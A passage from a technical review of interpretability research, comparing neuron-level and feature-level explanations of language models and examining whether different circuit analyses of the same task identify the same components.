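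Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, partly agrees with both sides, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors reasons that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the stream has a greater need for compression. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, 458,752 neurons in 32 layers all write to a stream with only 4,096 entries. Linsefors also notes that Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition of weights found fewer MLP subcomponents in use than there were neurons. If this view is right, SAEs may suit the stream but not the MLP neurons.

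### Goodfire's descriptions and the Fellows' output vectors

Tigges and colleagues tried to make description more rigorous in their November 2026 paper, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP block consists of many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends every token to a few of them.

The researchers define a neuron's role by its place in circuits, meaning which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. They group its activations by similar connections into "modes". Most neurons have a single mode or one that matters far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

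Research agents also wrote descriptions of the neurons, which the team tested in several ways:

- A judge model that read a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, as opposed to random text.
- When the researchers ablated a neuron and put back activations simulated from its description, they recovered 73% of the damage that could be restored. This covers only the neuron's strong activations.
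- Using the descriptions, a model wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The test with new texts is the most impressive, because a description that matched only an accidental pattern in the original passages would probably fail it. The 95% is less informative than it sounds, because comparing with random text makes it as easy for broad descriptions to score well as OpenAI's scoring did. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* uses a harder test for features, in which the judge must rank passages with low, medium and high activations, and only improvement over an uninformed guess counts. It reports hidden polysemanticity in features too.

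The 73% figure is more directly relevant to explanation because it measures whether the description preserves the neuron's effect on the model's predictions. Like OpenAI's ablation score, though, it doesn't show what that effect is.

Shone and Dunlap started from the output instead. They answer three objections that led researchers away from neurons. The first is that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. A neuron always adds the same vector, apart from its size and sign, so they asked how often that vector contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If the "John" neuron's output vector had mixed "John" with "radiator", the neuron would have added both every time, and its contribution would have been hard to interpret even with the prompt in view. Such mixing seems to be rare, occurring in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

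This answer works well for explaining a single output, where the neuron's contribution is what matters. It is less useful for predicting when the neuron will fire next, which requires describing its inputs, even if they have little in common.

The second objection is that representations change from layer to layer, so neurons in different layers would not be directly comparable. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. A researcher can therefore compare a neuron in layer 10 with one in layer 20 without first converting between the two layers' representations.

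### How many neurons are enough

Before these papers, the strongest evidence for neurons came from Arora and colleagues at the research lab Transluce and at Stanford, who compared the sizes of circuits. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". The researchers scored every neuron on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. They kept the highest-scoring neurons, set every other neuron to its average value, and measured how much of the preference remained on 40 other pairs.

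One study compared neurons' activations with the outputs of MLP blocks, which some earlier studies had used to represent neurons, and with features from SAEs. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs.

The reason is probably that the earlier comparisons counted coordinates of the block's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed, and this made neurons look diffuse. Each neuron adds a multiple of its output vector, which in this model has 4,096 entries, most of them nonzero. One active neuron therefore makes thousands of small changes to the output, and capturing its effect takes many coordinates.

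With integrated gradients as the scoring method, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. That gap closed too with RelP, which takes one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000 of those in the model, gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. The comparison somewhat favored the SAE circuits, because they could include the autoencoder's error as a node, although nobody can say what that error represents. The findings also held when the researchers scored neurons against zero instead of a matching sentence, and results from two Gemma 2 models supported them.

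Still, we should read "200 neurons are enough" narrowly. The test measures a choice between two forms of one verb. Mean ablation preserves whatever makes the model produce a verb at all. The attention heads also stay active, and in a sentence like "The secretaries near the cars have", they have to carry the subject's grammatical number past another noun.

Tigges and colleagues asked more generally how many neurons the model needs for all its predictions. On each token, they kept the strongest neurons in every layer and set the others to zero. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence on later neurons came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

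Bushnaq's warning about autoencoders also applies to this 2.9% rise, because a small percentage of the loss can correspond to a good deal of training. We would need to express both errors in the same terms before concluding that neurons lose less.

The result also came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so larger models needed more neurons.

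| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Whether neurons are "sparse" therefore depends on whether we mean the share of neurons involved or the number. The share is the natural measure for studying how the network organises its work, but the number matters to anyone who has to read the explanation, and 286,000 neurons for one token is far too many to read.

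In the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 62 layers, the figure is about 4,600 neurons per layer. Sparse autoencoders commonly keep between 32 and 150 features per layer. This difference does not by itself show a large advantage for features, because the two counts are comparable only at the same rise in loss, and the features leave part of the activations unexplained.

inneratom-ai also questions how far Goodfire's own figure generalises. Besides the experts that the router chooses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. If we count it, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons and not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together is more efficient, but the model then still needs 12% of them to stay within the same loss.

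Mixture-of-experts models raise a further problem for claims about description. Neurons in their experts look unusually selective, with their strongest activations on only a few distinct tokens, but each neuron receives only the tokens that the router sends to its expert. In two models other than Goodfire's, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity comes from the sorting. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

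The counts of 200 and 286,000 neurons differ because they are for different tasks. With everything else held at its average, 200 neurons are enough to distinguish "like" from "likes". The 286,000 are needed to preserve all of the model's predictions on arbitrary text with everything else set to zero, so they include neurons that do the same routine work on nearly every token. Explaining one output usually requires a narrow contrast like the first. The larger count matters for understanding everything a model does.

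### Whether neurons explain complex behaviour

The third objection that Shone and Dunlap consider is that a model spreads each fact over many neurons. They agree that it does, since making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed but still readable.

Explaining an answer by saying "because neuron N was active" can mislead unless we also say how many other neurons contributed in the same way. Suppose the right answer leads its nearest rival by 6 logits, and 20 neurons with relevant meanings each contribute 0.5 to that lead. Each neuron's activation made the answer somewhat more probable, but setting any one of them to zero leaves a lead of 5.5, so the model gives the same answer. The rival wins only after we remove 13 of them.

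This kind of spread doesn't require superposition. A model with 1,000 neurons for general concepts has almost 500,000 pairs of them, so it can distinguish far more facts than it has neurons, while each neuron still represents one general concept. The explanation of a fact is then a combination of neurons, none of which represents the fact by itself.

Criticism of the return to neurons mostly concerns this third question. According to Newsroom America, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and said that it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field.

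Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, which partly concedes the charge that it is a hunch, and Goodfire's companion paper has since supplied measurements. Hilton's objection is more serious. It could be correct even if Cammarata's estimate of 90% is also correct, because Cammarata is estimating how many neurons have a describable job, while Hilton is concerned with how much of the model's working anyone understands.

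testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a commentary on Goodfire's two pieces, makes the objection testable. People want interpretability in order to foresee behaviour that nobody expected, so it matters which texts the results come from. The commentary asks for tests on several kinds of unusual input: patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and jailbreaks. It also proposes a simple standard, that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt does.

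Description scores and neuron counts don't meet that standard. If a prompt mentions the Titanic, a report that the Titanic neuron fired adds nothing to what we could have guessed. The neurons that Arora and colleagues found on the question about Dallas are more informative, because they correspond to a step that the prompt leaves out, from the city to its state, and steering them changes the answer. Explanations of harder behaviour need this kind of evidence, whether they use neurons or features. Without it, a refusal under a jailbreak or a lie told to a user remains unexplained, even if every neuron and feature involved has an accurate label.

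## Whether different analyses name the same components

More than one set of neurons or heads might pass the tests described so far. Several recent studies have checked whether a second analysis of a task would identify much the same components as the first, and it often identified different ones. People assume the components would match when they speak of "the" circuit for a task, such as the 26 heads in GPT-2 small that find the indirect object.

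### Counting every explanation of a small network

In a very small network, researchers can search for explanations exhaustively. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to build XOR from simpler logic gates:

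(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

These are different algorithms. "A or B" has the same value on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and "A and B" also doesn't change between them, while "A and not B" and "B and not A" swap values. An explanation of the network has to specify which algorithm the network uses and which neurons compute each gate.

The researchers searched in both directions. Starting from the network, they ran every possible part of it by itself and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to label its neurons as logic gates that fit the activations, and found about 536 on average. The number is so high partly because someone has to decide which activations count as 1. For example, a neuron that adds its two inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It is an "or" gate if everything above 0.5 counts as 1, but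 an "and" gate if the cutoff is 1.5.

Researchers started from two algorithms for computing XOR and searched a network for neurons that could represent the intermediate values. They found 159 assignments of neurons to values that passed every interchange intervention, including at least one for each algorithm. Altogether, the network had more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

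When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the first search rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one either. Training one network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number. This gives some reason to hope that a language model, which performs many tasks, has fewer alternative explanations.

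### Nearly separate circuits for the same task

Different searches can find largely different circuits for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 small for circuits made of connections between components. After finding one circuit for the indirect object task, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit picked the right name on every test prompt. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit, compared with about 46 connections for two random sets of the same sizes. On eight other tasks, involving grammar and code, the overlap was between 5% and 11%.

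The penalty forced the circuits to differ, but circuits found without it differed too. Two circuits found by ordinary searches from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%, and twenty such circuits had only 20 connections in common.

The test was lenient, since a circuit only had to give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Chen and colleagues used another search method to look for circuits under this test and under a stricter one, which required matching the model's probabilities for every token. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% under the lenient test and by 34% under the stricter one. Some of the variety therefore comes from the leniency of the test.

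Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about why such circuits exist. Suppose three connections add 1, 2 and 3 to the right answer's lead. The third adds as much as the first two together, so two sets with no connection in common have the same effect. A large model has so many possible sets of connections that some should have nearly the same total effect. If the right answer leads by at least γ, and replacing the whole model with a circuit changes every logit by less than γ/2, the answer stays the same.

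The proof leaves out the rescaling between blocks and assumes that the effects of connections add up, which is often false, as self-repair shows. The counting argument shows only that two circuits match each other, so the proof also has to assume that both stay close to the full model. Because the totals have to match on every prompt, counting guarantees a match only for a limited number of prompts. The theorem makes it plausible that circuits are not unique, but the experiments are better evidence.

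Chen and colleagues conclude that several complete mechanisms are active side by side in the normal model, but their results make this doubtful. When they removed the first circuit and kept every other connection, accuracy fell to about 46%, roughly chance, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. If the second circuit worked independently of the first, accuracy should have stayed well above chance.

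A few connections seem to matter to most of the circuits. A circuit made of only the eleven connections that many circuits shared was over 90% accurate, and one made of only three of those reached 86.7%. The three run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to the values of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model had almost no effect, but removing all three cut accuracy to 31%. But when Chen and colleagues searched separately for each order of the names, they found good circuits without these three connections.

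This tiny circuit probably passes the test through a mechanism that the full model doesn't rely on. Its head appears to be one of the two negative name movers, which lower the logits of names they attend to. With nothing feeding its queries and keys, the head should attend equally to every position. Because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, the head would lower the logit of "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit.

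### Whether different circuits work differently

Two circuits that look different may do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on a task that induction heads can solve. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more words and the first five again, and should then repeat the target. The researchers ran automatic circuit discovery separately on words from four frequency ranges and on a mixed sample. They did this three times for each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, which gave 75 circuits.

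In the largest model, circuits for different word-frequency ranges overlapped by 37% on average, and two circuits for the same range overlapped by only 39%. Most of the difference between circuits came from repeating the search on a fresh sample of words, so the low overlap across ranges is little evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

Makou and colleagues then started from the connections common to all five conditions and added those found for only one frequency range. These additions helped on other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on their own. Copying internal states from a run on one range into a run on another also transferred the target word at least 94% of the time, except in the smallest model. The researchers found no reliable sign that the computations differed, even though the circuits did.

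A negative result like this is only convincing if the tests could have found a difference. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to ignore it and give a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six models, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and giving memorised answers relied on MLP blocks. The circuits for the two tasks overlapped by 21%, and connections specific to one task did not help with the other. The same tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

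### Several mechanisms under one label

A single circuit can also hide a real difference. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) combined sums with questions about which object is in which box and searched for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the top 5% of connections each time.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on sums | Faithfulness on boxes |
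|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is mostly two circuits put together, though its high faithfulness makes it look like a good explanation of both tasks. Of its connections, 15% were otherwise found only in the circuit for sums, 55% only in the circuit for boxes, 28% in both and 2% in neither.

The same thing can happen within what people regard as one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness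 of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms. A failure in one direction may only mean that the harder variant needs everything the easier one does, plus something more. Overlap between circuits did little to distinguish these cases. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that worked in one, and 0.45 for pairs that worked in neither.

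Rai and colleagues suggest that, before looking for a circuit, researchers group prompts by which connections have high attribution scores. This grouping separated different tasks completely and mostly separated the variants in the seven clearest pairs. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

### Choices made by the analyst

Two people can also study the same model on the same task and disagree because they chose different settings. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often this would happen if a company had to document how its system reaches decisions, as the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The test case was again GPT-2 small and the indirect object task. Mahale varied seven choices, using only settings from published tools. These choices included how to score connections, what to replace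 activations with and how to measure success.

Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the rules. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of where it mainly lay (early, middle or late layers) and how large it was. The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, produced for 41% of circuits, was that the behaviour depended on many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common, produced for 28%, was that it depended on a few components, mainly in late layers.

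Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statement, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. Random circuits compared in the same way disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the method's circuits agree more often than random ones, but not often enough for an auditor to rely on them. Fixing the measure of success, the most influential of the seven choices, lowered the original disagreement only from 73.2% to 59.4%.

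Mahale also argues that these circuits are not versions of one mechanism, although Makou and colleagues' result might suggest they are. If they were, they should get the same prompts right, but their agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.015, where 1 is perfect. However, a third of the circuits had just ten connections, and the smallest circuits picked the right name about half the time, as guessing would, so they provide little evidence about how many mechanisms there are. Among large circuits, which were about 95% accurate, kappa was still below 0.05. Their mistakes therefore fell on different prompts, although they may have got the rest right for the same reason.

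The choice of replacement value can even determine whether a group of neurons seems to matter. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that affected its answers to questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while ablating random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also did almost nothing. Their activations typically had a magnitude of about 2.5 and varied by only about 0.12 between questions. They are a real example of the nearly constant neuron, since the model depends on their usual activations but there is no sign that these carry information about a particular city.

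### Separate groups of neurons that each change the answer

In a demonstration from Goodfire's essay on neurons, removing 18 neurons made Qwen3-32B answer "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Yavuz investigated how many neurons such a demonstration needs and whether other neurons would also work. The experiments used three smaller models and two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the activations they had on a question about only the first step.

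This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "France", in 28 of 32 cases, while changing 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. A few neurons were often enough, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the answer. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer had led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had led by more. (Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results.)

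The answer needed both subsets, so they are closer to the opposite of redundant. If they were backups for each other, the answer would stay the same if only one were changed. Suppose "Paris" leads by 2 logits and changing either subset reduces that lead by 3. Each change then reverses the answer, so two different activation claims are true at once. Some of the effect may also be general disruption, because activations from an unrelated question removed most of the lead too.

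### Telling the causes apart

Analyses can disagree because the model has redundant components, because it uses different mechanisms for different prompts, or because the analysts made different choices. Testing each explanation requires a different experiment.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy in the model | Remove each circuit from the intact model, then remove both | The behaviour survives either removal but not both |
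| Different mechanisms for different prompts | Find a circuit for each group of prompts and test it on the others | Circuits work within groups but fail between them, in both directions |
| The analyst's choices | Keep the model and prompts fixed, and change one setting or the random start | Circuits differ about as much as they did between the original analyses |

The evidence is strongest that the analyst's choices affect which components an analysis names. Chen and colleagues got different circuits from automatic circuit discovery just by changing the arbitrary order in which it examined the heads in a layer. Rai and colleagues' seven pairs are good evidence that a model can use different mechanisms within one task. GPT-2's backup heads show that redundancy exists, but none of these studies shows that two whole circuits can replace each other in an intact model. Makou and colleagues say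 that their results are consistent with such redundancy but don't establish it, and that only ablating several circuits could establish it.

The causes can also combine. If two connections do nearly the same job, a search that removes connections one at a time will keep whichever it examines last. With even a little redundancy in the model, a trivial choice of settings can therefore produce very different circuits.

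### What to do with several explanations

One response, proposed by Mahale, is for anyone who files an explanation to list the defensible settings, fix in advance how a circuit becomes a statement, and publish the share of settings that lead to the most common statement. This would expose fragile claims. In Mahale's study, even the vaguest kind of statement reached only 73%, below the loosest standard of 80%. But the share depends on which circuits are counted. One measure of success supplied 52% of Mahale's circuits, because the size rule rejected most of those from the other three measures. Many of the circuits also barely did the task. The share would be more informative if circuits had to do the task well enough before being counted.

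Another option is to name only what the explanations have in common. This worked for Makou and colleagues when they kept the connections found in at least three of five conditions, which did practically as well as a full circuit in all but the smallest model. Requiring complete agreement removes too much, since the connections found in all five conditions kept only 14% of a full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. The approach can't help when two groups of neurons don't overlap at all, as in Yavuz's experiments. The three connections in GPT-2 also show that a shared core can do a task in its own way.

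Researchers can also describe the mechanism more abstractly. The description "the model finds the earlier occurrence and copies what came next" fits all of Makou and colleagues' circuits, and swapping internal states between conditions gave independent support for it. But in the XOR network, the only description that covers both algorithms is that the network computes XOR, which we knew before analysing it. Vaguer descriptions can also still disagree. When Mahale reduced the statements to early, middle or late layers, without holding size fixed, 57% of pairs differed.

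Finally, one can accept several explanations and choose between them by purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. Someone who wants to turn "Paris" into "France" can use either of two separate groups of neurons. This approach doesn't help with the XOR network, where Méloux and colleagues deliberately held the purpose fixed. It also won't satisfy a regulator who asks how a system reached a decision and hears "early layers" from one analyst and "late layers" from another.

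### Consequences for activation claims and component claims

Activation claims are affected least when analyses name different components. "With this neuron at zero, the model would not have written 'Scar'" is about one change on one prompt, so finding another circuit can't make it false. But if there is another circuit, we can't call the neuron *the* reason, or infer that a neuron outside the first circuit made no difference. A circuit found on a whole dataset is also a poor basis for an activation claim about a single prompt, because the model may use only one of the circuit's combined mechanisms on that prompt.

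A component claim such as "this head belongs to the mechanism for indirect objects" is more open to challenge, because it assumes that there is only one such mechanism. Chen and colleagues' two circuits for this task shared 64% of their components and 4% of their connections. Much of the overlap in components could be due to chance, because each circuit included around 70% of all the components in the model, and two random selections of that size would share about 54%.

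A list of components can also score higher than the circuit it came from. When Makou and colleagues kept all the outgoing connections of the components in their shared core, rather than only those the search had selected, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. Passing such a test shows that the listed heads are enough when they can send information anywhere, but not that the proposed connections are right.

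Claims about a component are safer when they rest on more than its membership in one circuit. In the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head were in the core of components shared by every condition. Across the models, such heads also had stronger weight connections to earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers. This gives us some confidence that these heads take part in copying, even though no two searches agreed on the rest of the circuit.
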